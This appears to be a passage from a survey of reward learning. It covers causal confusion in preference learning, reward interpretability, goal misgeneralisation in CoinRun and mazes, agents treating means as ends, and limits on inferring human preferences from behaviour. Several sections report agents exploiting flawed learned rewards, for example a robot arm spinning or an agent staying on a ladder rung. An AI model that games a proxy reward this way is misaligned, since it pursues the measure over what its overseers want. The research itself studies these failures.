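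They tested both procedures in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of three treatments. The target environment had altered clinical dynamics, and the reference action was to give no treatment. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the joint procedure reduced the average squared error in the target's state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The procedures led to very similar treatment choices and differed mainly in how accurately they predicted the value of those choices.

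A third procedure started from the two-stage solution and learned a joint correction. Its regret was also 0.168, but the error in its recovered reward was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the two-stage procedure and 4.8 for the fully joint one. Much of this error came from poor estimates for the no-treatment action. The calculation subtracts that action's estimated value from the value of every other action, so one bad estimate distorts all the rewards in that state.

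## Does the learner mistake accompanying features or means for the goal?

In MAGICAL's colour-matching task, a learner could conclude that the goal was to collect blue blocks, because the region was blue in every demonstration. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, deliberately built such coincidences into six small grid tasks. In three of them, the agent walks to a goal cell while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent always walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a perfect sign of success, even though the water would also settle if the agent stopped anywhere else.

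The corridor shows why this can mislead a learner. Suppose episodes last ten steps, start in A or B, and always go straight to C. Under reward 1, an episode from A returns 9 and one from B returns 10. A reward of 1 for each step that doesn't disturb the water gives 8 and 9. The two returns differ by 1 under both rewards, so even unlimited noisy comparisons of these episodes can't distinguish the rewards. But an agent trained on the water reward will stand in A for all ten steps and never reach C.

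One more episode would expose the error. If the agent walks from A to B and stops there, the water reward gives 9, which is more than the 8 for walking on to C. A person who wants the agent in C will prefer the episode that ends there.

### High accuracy, poor behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this error in simulated robots. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. The researchers took an expert policy and made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, which produced episodes of very different quality. A program then compared every pair of episodes by true return, without error.

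The researchers fitted a neural network to these comparisons and tested it on 1,770 comparisons of new episodes. They then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps and measured its true return. The table shows the averages of three runs with 780, 7,140 and 52,326 training comparisons. The last column gives the results of training on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | True return | Success rate | With the true reward |
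|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 94 → 96 → 97% | −13 → −12 → −43 | 4 → 5 → 10% | −6, 83% |
| Feeding | 89 → 96 → 98% | −153 → −45 → −27 | 6 → 44 → 60% | 129, 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 87 → 92 → 93% | −57 → −68 → −47 | 0 → 0.3 → 1% | 248, 97% |

More comparisons made the learned reward more accurate on every task, but they improved the policy much only in Feeding. In Reacher, the largest dataset gave the most accurate reward and the worst true return. Poor policy training can't explain this, because the Reacher policy earned 45.0 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward earned only 3.4 under it. The Reacher policy learned the wrong behaviour because the learned reward scored that behaviour highly.

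The arm in Reacher folded up and spun as fast as it could. In the training episodes, higher joint speeds went with slightly higher rewards, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected its accuracy at moderate speeds, but the trained policy reached speeds far outside the data, where the small weight produced a large reward. Joint speed therefore caused high regret after training, despite the network's low error on the data.

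In the feeding task, the network learned the wrong reward for a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower signed difference between their positions instead of a smaller distance. Both measures fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

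### Which part of the problem is the data?

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and motor effort, but the network also received the arm's angles and speeds and the target's coordinates. Tien and colleagues call such inputs distractor features. Removing all of them improved the policy drastically, and the more of them remained, the worse it did. Removing them also slightly raised accuracy on new comparisons, so the data contained some evidence against them. In Feeding, removing the distractors didn't help, because the misleading feature was not one of them.

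Larger networks did not reliably help either. Results improved steadily with network size only on Feeding with the largest dataset. In one comparison of two network sizes, the larger network's reward was closer to the true reward on the training data (an EPIC distance of 0.21 versus 0.23) but further from it on the states that the trained policy visited (0.71 versus 0.60).

With unlimited data, noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than error-free ones, but in these experiments mistakes in the comparisons led to worse policies. Even when one simulated user chose exactly as the learning formula assumes, the resulting policies did far worse than those learned from error-free answers.

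In Itch Scratching, the network received the contact position, the previous position and the force, which together were enough to work out whether the robot had scratched. It still failed to combine them, even with more data, larger networks and no distractors. Performance improved drastically when the researchers added a single input indicating whether a scratch had taken place.

A version of Feeding shows the opposite problem, in which the reward network lacks information it needs. When the researchers hid the information about the food from the network, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food either. This was possible because the true reward penalised spills, whereas a learned reward can't penalise an event that its inputs don't show.

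The researchers also tried Half Cheetah, where the rewards learned from the two larger datasets roughly agreed with the true reward. Nearly all of the true reward comes from forward speed, which was one of the inputs, so this result is weak evidence about learning rewards that combine several features.

### Looking inside a learned reward

A tester who suspects that a learned reward relies on the wrong feature can examine the reward function itself. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used two kinds of map to see which parts of an image affect the reward. A saliency map shows how much the reward would change if each pixel changed slightly. An occlusion map shows how much it changes when one region of the image is blurred. The researchers used the maps to guess what the function was calculating, then tested these guesses with altered images.

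Michaud and colleagues gave the learner an easy task by training it directly on the true reward values from an expert's episodes. In one grid, a goal block appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earned 1 for covering it. Under the true rule, the reward depends on whether a goal is visible in the image before the move and whether the agent covers it afterwards. A saliency map showed that the learned function relied almost entirely on the image after the move. They guessed that it gave 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise.

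Tests with altered images confirmed this. When the goal block was deleted, the output was close to 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. When there were two goal blocks and the agent covered one, the output was close to 0 because the other was still visible. With many goal blocks, the output was negative.

The error did little harm in a new grid with goals in both corners. The learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly lower for other moves, so reaching a goal was still the best move. Policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. The learned reward would fail badly in a grid with an object that deletes all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

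Atari games gave a similar result. In Seaquest, the learned reward depended mostly on the score display, an information leak that the wrappers in seals remove. In Breakout, it depended on the ball, because the displayed score changes one step too late to help. Hiding the score made the learned reward in Seaquest much noisier, but a policy trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 712 when the score was visible. Policies trained on the true reward earned 934 points with the score hidden and 1,746 with it visible.

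These maps therefore show what a reward depends on, but not whether that dependence will affect behaviour. They don't separate harmful changes in output from harmless ones, such as those caused by potential shaping. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) tries to reduce this problem by using the structure of reward functions to simplify a learned reward before inspection. Michaud and colleagues also warn that a clean-looking map can give a false sense of security. The altered images are a stronger test. They require no program that calculates the true reward, only the right answer for each altered image, but the tester has to think of the right alteration.

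### Finding episodes that separate the feature from the goal

In principle, a learner can distinguish an accompanying feature from the goal using a comparison in which one appears without the other, such as stopping in B with still water. The evidence that learners can find such comparisons by themselves is mixed.

Tien and colleagues tried collecting comparisons of the latest policy's behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues do. In each of 50 rounds, they added ten new episodes and retrained the reward and the policy. Accuracy stayed high, but the policies still performed poorly. Penalising the policy for leaving the training data made the results worse, because the policy exploited the network that calculated the penalty. The researchers describe the first experiment as preliminary and think other versions of the penalty might work.

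Chen and colleagues had more success by selecting informative comparisons. Their method keeps a full ranking of the episodes it has already asked about, then picks the recorded episode whose place in that ranking would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. In a water task with lava to avoid, the average return over five runs was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference comparison, mainly because fewer runs settled on the water. In the task where the agent has to find the right door, every method did badly. The researchers call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong", and two other methods of choosing comparisons often did no better than the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues' method also chooses only among recorded episodes, so it can't help if the agent never stopped in the wrong place in any of them.

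People can also supply the missing information directly. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) proposes asking them for a short reason with each preference. A reason such as "it reached the goal" would rule out the water at once, as long as the person knows and states the real reason.

### When the reward is right but the policy is not

A policy can also pursue an accompanying feature when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

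This is goal misgeneralisation. The agent would have received no reward for running past the coin, but training never produced a case where that mattered. To distinguish this failure from incompetence, the researchers compared how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that walked to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got stuck.

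A tester can tell the two errors apart by scoring the policy with the reward it was trained on. The spinning arm scores very well on its learned reward, so the reward is wrong. The CoinRun agent scores badly once the coin moves, which shows that the fault is in the policy. Retraining the CoinRun agent with the same reward in more varied levels can correct it, whereas further training on Reacher's learned reward would only reinforce the spinning.

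In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent had to find cheese near the top right corner. It kept relying on the location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

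In another of their mazes, the agent earned a reward for every chest it opened, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. It had come to treat keys as worth collecting for their own sake, rather than as a means of opening chests.

### Paying for the stepping stone

A learned reward can give value to a means as if it were the goal if people judge behaviour partly by what it will lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook more vegetables, but if she dislikes it and chose them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

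In Marklund and colleagues' model, a person compares two stretches of behaviour by bootstrapped return, which is the reward collected along the stretch plus the value of the state where it ends. If the person compares two single steps from the same state, the reward of the starting state cancels, and the choice depends on the difference in value between the states reached. The usual learning formula leaves out future value, so it treats the whole difference as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

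They designed a three-state environment to show the damage. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of reaching a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. From there the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The agent should maximise its average reward per step.

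Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/30. A full round takes 32 steps on average, 30 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or 0.59 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 1 for the stepping stone instead of −1. A round then earns 21, or 0.66 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. The agent trained on this reward stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

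If it took only 15 steps on average to leave the common state, a round would last 17 steps and earn 1.24 per step under the same faulty reward. The agent would keep completing rounds, so the error would do no harm. The break-even point is an average of 19 steps in the common state.

If the learned reward equals the value function, the error is much larger. With the common state set to 0, the stepping stone is worth 17.8 and the goal 19.4. A mixture of 91% true reward and 9% value still traps the agent. Marklund and colleagues proved that any share of value, however small, traps the agent if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

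An environment is susceptible when its high-reward states are hard to revisit and it also has high-value states that are easy to revisit but whose own reward is well below average. The open corridor lacks the first property. If a learner there uses the cells' values of 8.1, 9 and 10 as their rewards, the agent still walks to C and stays, because it can collect the highest reward at every step. After the roadblock, C is far away and B is easy to occupy. Under the same reward, staying in B is worth 90 and taking the eight-step detour is worth 47.8, so the agent stays in B.

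The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues point to similar behaviour in a 2018 study of Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. A learned reward function gave the agent reward for being on the ladder's top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. The agent can remain on the rung for any length of time, but it can't revisit the end of the level.

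### When the mistake is harmless

People may instead judge how good each decision was. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, assume that people prefer the stretch with less regret, meaning its actions gave up less of the return the agent could have earned. Suppose every step earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both total −2, but the steps away make the journey four steps longer. Most people would prefer the steps towards the goal, while the usual formula predicts they would be indifferent.

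If people compare in this way but the algorithm assumes that they add up rewards, it learns the optimal advantage of each action, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. When this advantage is used as the reward, the highest possible return from every state is 0, and the agent gets it by always taking the best action. The best policies are therefore exactly the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor.

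In the three-state environment, the agent's behavior depends on whether the learner mistakes the value function or the advantage function for the reward. The value function gives 17.8 for every step on the stepping stone. The advantage function gives −1.59 for staying there and 0 for moving on, so the agent moves on. The advantage function is in effect the true reward after potential shaping, with the value function as the potential, so the agent can't collect the value of a state repeatedly.

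In experiments on small grids, Knox and colleagues found that agents learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward, because the advantage shows immediately whether an action was good. They suggest this may explain why the usual formula works so well in practice even though it describes people poorly. In their interpretation, developers who train a chat model to give the highest-scoring answer at each turn, without counting later turns, are also using the learned score as an advantage.

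An advantage function is a safe reward only if the dynamics stay the same, as the experiments with AIRL showed, and the best action in each state scores 0. Comparisons between stretches of equal length can't ensure the second condition, for the same reason they failed in the EarlyTerm tasks. If some loop of moves has a positive total, the agent may never finish the task, and if every loop has a negative total, it will end the episode even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned function as a reward with taking the highest-scoring action. The two methods gave different returns in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

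The paper's remedy is to let the comparisons include steps after the end of an episode, which always have a reward of 0. This gives the learner a fixed reference point, and in 30 grids it moved the score of the best action closer to 0. The effect on performance is less certain because the paper is inconsistent about which agents benefit. In the text, they are agents that use the function as a reward, but in a figure caption, they are agents that take the highest-scoring action.

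### Comparisons that end in the same place

A tester can reveal that a learned reward favors a means to the goal by comparing stretches that start and end in the same state. The value of the final state is then the same for each stretch, so only the rewards along the way affect the choice. In the three-state environment, one stretch could stay on the stepping stone for 32 steps while another makes a full round and returns to it. The true totals are −32 and 19, so a person should strongly prefer the round. Under the faulty reward that gives 1 for the stepping stone, the totals are 32 and 21, which predicts the opposite preference.

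Longer stretches alone don't solve the problem. They contain more reward relative to the single value at the end, but Marklund and colleagues expect the learned reward to still mix reward and value, and even a small share of value can trap the agent. The researchers leave experiments on remedies to future work.

Another option is to include people's expectations in the learning formula. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) showed theoretically that if people choose by bootstrapped return, a learner can infer people's goals even when their beliefs about the future are wrong.

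## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from how they choose?

Every method so far assumes a rule for how the demonstrator chooses, such as Boltzmann rationality. No such rule describes people exactly, so a learner that watches people must use the same behaviour to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it.

### One policy, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model the link between reward and behaviour as a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of a person's skill, habits and biases. A planner p and a reward R explain an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the learner knows the complete policy and the environment's dynamics.

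In the open corridor, suppose a person walks to C and stays there. At least three planner-reward pairs explain this.

| Planner | Reward | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: chooses the policy with the highest return | 1 in C, 0 elsewhere | Help the person reach C |
| Perverse: chooses the policy with the lowest return | −1 in C, 0 elsewhere | Keep the person out of C |
| Indifferent: returns "walk to C and stay" for any reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing, since no outcome matters to the person |

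Watching the person in more environments doesn't help. The roadblock separated reward 1 from reward 2 only because the demonstrator was known to be rational. If the person takes the eight-step detour, the perverse pair still fits, because reversing the reward turns the detour's return of 4.78 into −4.78, the lowest available. The indifferent planner also fits, with a longer list of what the person does in each situation.

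Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward. With a known, rational planner, behaviour in the corridor at least narrowed B's reward to between −9 and 1.

If every reward remains possible, an assistant has no safe policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals. When rewards can take any value from −1 to 1, every policy has some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose an assistant has to put a person in one of two rooms at each step. If it always chooses the left room, the person may value that room at −1 and the other at 1, so its regret is 2 per step, the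 maximum. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case regret to 1 per step, and no policy can do better.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Results like this, known as no-free-lunch theorems, are common in machine learning. They rarely matter in practice because learners favour simple explanations. For example, infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a straight line, but we have good reason to choose the line. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference for simplicity, Occam's razor, does not identify the right planner and reward.

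Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object. The proof turns a program for any compatible planner-reward pair into a program for the indifferent pair by adding three instructions. The first applies the planner to the reward to get the policy, the second wraps that policy in a planner that ignores its input, and the third supplies a reward of zero. If these instructions take c bits, the indifferent pair is at most c bits longer than any other compatible pair, including the simplest. For example, if the shortest program for the pair we are looking for has a million bits and c is 500, the indifferent pair needs at most 1,000,500 bits.

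The same construction works for a greedy planner, which looks only at the immediate reward, combined with a reward of 1 for each observed action and 0 for any other. The perverse pair is even easier to construct, because the program only has to put a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner to cancel it. A reward and its opposite are therefore always about equally simple when each is paired with the planner that fits it.

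"About" here means "within c bits", and c depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true planner and reward, while every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the theorem to reasonable languages, in which instructions such as "ignore the input" or "reverse the sign" are short. They rely on intuition to judge how short these instructions must be.

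The constant also affects probabilities, because the usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each additional bit. A 20-bit difference makes a hypothesis about a million times less likely, so the theorem allows a learner to strongly favour the rational pair over the perverse one. But this preference would come from the choice of language, and observing the person's behaviour could not confirm or correct it, because both pairs predict the same actions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics, where the relative probabilities of two theories that make identical predictions also never change. This does no harm in physics, since either theory will do for making predictions, but an assistant that has to choose between a reward and its opposite can't treat them as interchangeable.

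Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair we would find reasonable is much more complex than the simplest ones. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The indifferent pair needs no such detail because it counts nothing as a bias. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

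This argument is weaker than the proofs. A reasonable pair may well be complex, but human behaviour is too, so the pair's complexity matters only if another program produces the same behaviour more briefly. If a brain contains goals and a procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for the behaviour might reproduce those parts. The conjecture requires that no short program can work out the biases from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the long, unsuccessful search for such a method by philosophers and economists, and call this evidence indicative but not a proof. The proven results don't depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair were the simplest, the indifferent and perverse pairs would be at most c bits more complex.

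Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. A penalty for slow programs does not exclude the indifferent planner, which takes barely longer to run than the policy. A limit on the complexity of the reward alone allows a reward of zero, and a limit on the planner alone allows the greedy planner. Requiring the reward and the planner to be equally complex would exclude all these pairs, but not mixtures that use the indifferent planner in half the states and the greedy one in the rest.

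### Predicting people is not enough

The theorems show that a learner given only a person's complete policy and a general preference for simplicity cannot be relied on to recover the person's reward. More demonstrations, more environments or a faster computer would not change this. The theorems don't rule out predicting what the person will do, or inferring a reward when the learner knows the planner. They also don't show that people have no preferences, or how much a learner would have to assume to find them.

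A machine that can predict what a person would do can imitate that person, but Paul Christiano explained in a 2015 essay why it needs more than prediction to do better. He described an "easy goal inference problem", in which the learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considered even this version wide open.

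Suppose a chess player who is trying to win overlooks a threat and loses her queen. A perfect model of the player predicts the blunder, and a machine that copies the model will blunder too. To play better on her behalf, the machine must treat winning as her goal and losing the queen as a mistake. This requires a model of her errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair" because it determines which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Making predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve a model, doesn't help here, because a model that treats the blunder as a mistake can predict the same moves as one that treats it as a wish to lose the queen.

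In chess, we know the aim and can calculate the mistakes. Christiano accepts that simple error models also work in other narrow areas, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks cognitive science may eventually show that the question has no well-defined answer. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which most people would not want a machine to pursue for them.

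### Assumptions about people

One reply is that people infer each other's wishes every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern which goals are plausible and what counts as choosing well.

The modest assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want can exclude many explanations of their behaviour. In the corridor, it excludes the perverse pair, since someone who dislikes C would do better by moving at random than by staying there. It also excludes the indifferent pair, because every policy earns the same under a reward of zero. But it doesn't exclude the greedy planner with a reward for each observed action, which earns the highest return possible. We still can't tell which actions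 are mistakes, and the assumption may be false in some situations because a bias can lead people to do worse than chance.

Stronger assumptions narrow down the reward further but are more likely to be wrong. Boltzmann-rationality is a normative assumption that determines the planner completely once we know β. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong an assumption for people, and they consider simplicity too weak. They hope to find a minimal set of assumptions between the two that would let a learner infer the rest from data.

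### Speech and the inside of the head

Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem, because speech is also behaviour. The complete policy includes everything the person would say, and a perverse planner is as consistent with the person saying "I want to go to C" as with their walking there. We can take the statement at face value only if we make an assumption about the planner, namely that people usually know what they want and say so. This assumption is plausible and far less demanding than a full theory of human choice.

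Behaviour alone doesn't show how a person reaches a decision, because two people can act identically for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only four tens would beat it. Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two rewards are exact opposites in this hand.

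If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we could tell which explanation is true. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But this works only if we know that a quantity labelled "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning. Brains have no such labels, so a psychologist or neuroscientist would need further assumptions to decide which activity represents a belief and which a wish.

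In everyday life, we would watch how Alice plays another hand in which she knows Bob's cards. That would satisfy most people, but only because they already assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows and wants roughly the same thing in both hands.

### Learning from tasks with known rewards

A learner can also get the missing information from tasks whose rewards are already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. For each training task, the network receives recorded behaviour and a separate set of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network turns the behaviour into a summary of the task, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions. For a new task,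 the network receives behaviour but no reward labels, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on the predicted rewards.

The network can use the labels to learn how the demonstrator's choices relate to reward, which it can't learn from behaviour alone. If the demonstrator always heads for the cell with the lowest reward in the labelled tasks, the network can learn to assign the lowest reward to the cell the demonstrator heads for. Nobody has to specify this rule in advance, but the demonstrator has to choose the same way in the new task.

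Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, as training data increases, the predicted reward approaches the average of all the rewards the demonstrator might have, weighted by their probability given the behaviour. The best policy for this average has the highest expected true return achievable with the same information. Suppose that in the training tasks, demonstrators who walk to C have reward 1 half the time and reward 2 the other half. Both rewards produce the same behaviour in the open corridor, so the network predicts 0.25 for B, halfway between 0 and 0.5. After the roadblock, staying in B appears to be worth 2.5 and the detour 4.78, so the agent takes the detour. The network still can't identify the true reward, but its agent avoids the worse mistake, staying in B when reward 1 is true.

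The guarantee requires that demonstrations come from the same distribution in training and in use, that labelled states come from every part of the state space, and that the true reward vary continuously from state to state. It also requires that training find the best possible network of its kind, which nobody can ensure in practice.

The experiments used Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In the reaching task, the arm moves to a goal, and in the pick-and-place task, it carries an object to a goal. The network normally learned from 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. The researchers scored the final policies by the fraction of the initial distance to the goal they covered, so a policy that reached the goal exactly scored 1.

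In some demonstrations, the arm only gestured towards the goal without picking anything up. Policies trained on the learned rewards still scored 0.82 on average at pick-and-place, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. In a harder set of demonstrations, the arm circled a wrong position. The scores were 0.93 for reaching and 0.78 for pick-and-place, compared with 0.96 and 0.90 with the true reward. Behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL scored 0 or less on both of these tests, but they had no labelled tasks to learn from, so the comparison mainly shows how much the labels help.

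The network handled consistent errors better than random ones. If an arm always moves to the mirror image of the goal, its behaviour still identifies the goal exactly, and the network can undo the error once it has learned the pattern. Random movements remove some of the information about the goal.

With fewer labels (80 training tasks with 100 labelled states each), the score on the harder demonstrations fell to 0.50 for reaching and 0.02 for pick-and-place. Some learned rewards also gave high values to states that the labels did not cover, and the policies exploited them. Pick-and-place was especially sensitive to this. Its reward jumps when the object reaches the goal, so the continuity assumption doesn't hold there either.

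A version of the method that receives the complete policy scored close to the maximum with six kinds of biased demonstrator on small grid tasks that Shah and colleagues introduced in 2019. It matched or beat an earlier method that learns a planner from the same labelled examples and then uses that planner to infer the reward.

All the demonstrators in these experiments were programs, and the labels came from the simulator. With people, researchers would first have to find tasks where the true reward is known. A game with points could provide labels, but a player may also want to finish quickly or impress a friend, which would make the labels wrong. People would also have to make the same kinds of mistakes in the game as in the decisions a machine is meant to help with. This assumption seems more reasonable for two similar games than for a game and the design of a city, where nobody can provide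 the labels. Schwarzer and colleagues leave estimating labels from sources such as preferences or facial expressions to future work.

### When beliefs are unknown too

A person can also act against their own interests because they are mistaken about the world. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct will then infer the wrong reward. In RiskyPath, for example, the person underestimates the danger of the shortcut.

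In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how far unknown beliefs limit predictions when the goal and the planner are known. They consider an AI system that chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to an internal model of cause and effect. They assume that the observer knows the utility and has unlimited data on the system's decisions and their results. They also assume that the system is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment. They then ask what the observer can conclude about the system's choices in a new environment.

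Bellot and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. There are five equally common types of patient, which the observer can't tell apart. Treatment 1 helps 60% of patients and treatment 0 helps 40%, so the system chooses treatment 1. Now every patient also takes a drug that brings their blood pressure to a level that only two of the five types had before. The researchers construct two models that fit all the original data. In one, treatment 1 will now help 80% of patients and treatment 0 will help 20%. In the other, treatment 1 will help 40% and treatment 0 will help 80%. The observer can't know which model the system uses, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

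The data still limit how strongly the system can prefer either treatment. The results are known for the 40% of patients who already had the new blood pressure. Treatment 1 helped all of them and treatment 0 helped half, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2 averaged over all patients. For the other 60%, the system may hold any belief about the drug's effect, and that belief can add or subtract up to 0.6. The expected advantage of treatment 1 is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8. If 90% of patients had already had the new blood pressure and the known advantage were still 0.2, the range would be 0.1 to 0.3, and the observer could be sure the system would not choose treatment 0.

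Bellot and colleagues proved a general version of this calculation and showed that the range it gives can't be narrowed without further information. Data from several environments can narrow it, since each may reveal results that the others leave unknown. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not what, they can't exclude any decision, however much data they have from the original environment. Knowing how common each blood pressure will be in the new environment sometimes helps. In the example, though, the observer still can't exclude either treatment after learning that 90% of the new patients have high blood pressure, compared with 40% of the original ones.

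Behaviour also reveals some of the system's other beliefs, but not all. Bellot and colleagues call a decision harmful to a patient if another decision would have led to a better result. Since treatment 0 helps 40% of patients in the original environment, the system can believe that choosing treatment 1 harms at most 40% of them. The researchers call a decision fair if the expected result for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, such as another sex. Behaviour reveals almost nothing about whether the system believes its decisions are fair, because any record of behaviour is compatible with the belief that group membership makes no difference and with the belief that it makes a large one.

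These limits widen when the goal is also uncertain. Suppose the system pursues its own measure of health instead of the recorded one, and the observer knows only that when the recorded result is good, the system's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The guaranteed range for treatment 1's advantage then grows from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.64, 0.82]. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two measures are related, the advantage can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the observer can't use the original data to predict which treatment the system will choose.

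## How much does a wrong model of the person distort the inferred reward?

No model of how people choose is exactly right. Psychologists can improve reward learning by correcting the model one bias at a time if a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. But if a tiny mistake in the model can reverse the inferred reward, improving the model may help little until it is perfect.

### A walk past the doughnut shop

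Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day arrives, some of them take the $100 instead of waiting one more day. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that an agent with a fixed discount factor never reverses its preference like this, while every other form of discounting can produce such reversals. The best-known alternative, hyperbolic discounting, divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, the $110 is worth 3.44 at the start and the $100 is worth 3.23. On the thirtieth day, the $110 is worth 55 and the $100 is worth 100.

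*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a learner that allows for this bias. Its simulated agents walk around a street grid looking for somewhere to eat. Suppose Alice starts nine steps from a vegetarian café and six steps from a doughnut shop. A second branch of the doughnut shop is seven steps away, on her route to the café. The café is worth 18 to her and a doughnut is worth 10. At the start, the café is worth 18/10 = 1.8 after discounting and the nearer doughnut shop is worth 10/7 = 1.43, so she sets off for the café. Six steps later, the café is three steps away and worth 4.5, but the second doughnut shop is one step away and worth 5, so she goes in and has a doughnut.

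Alice is a naive discounter, meaning she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Beth has the same preferences but is a sophisticated discounter, who does foresee it, so she takes an eleven-step route to the café that avoids the second doughnut shop. At the start, that route is worth 1.5 to her, which is still more than the nearer doughnut shop is worth.

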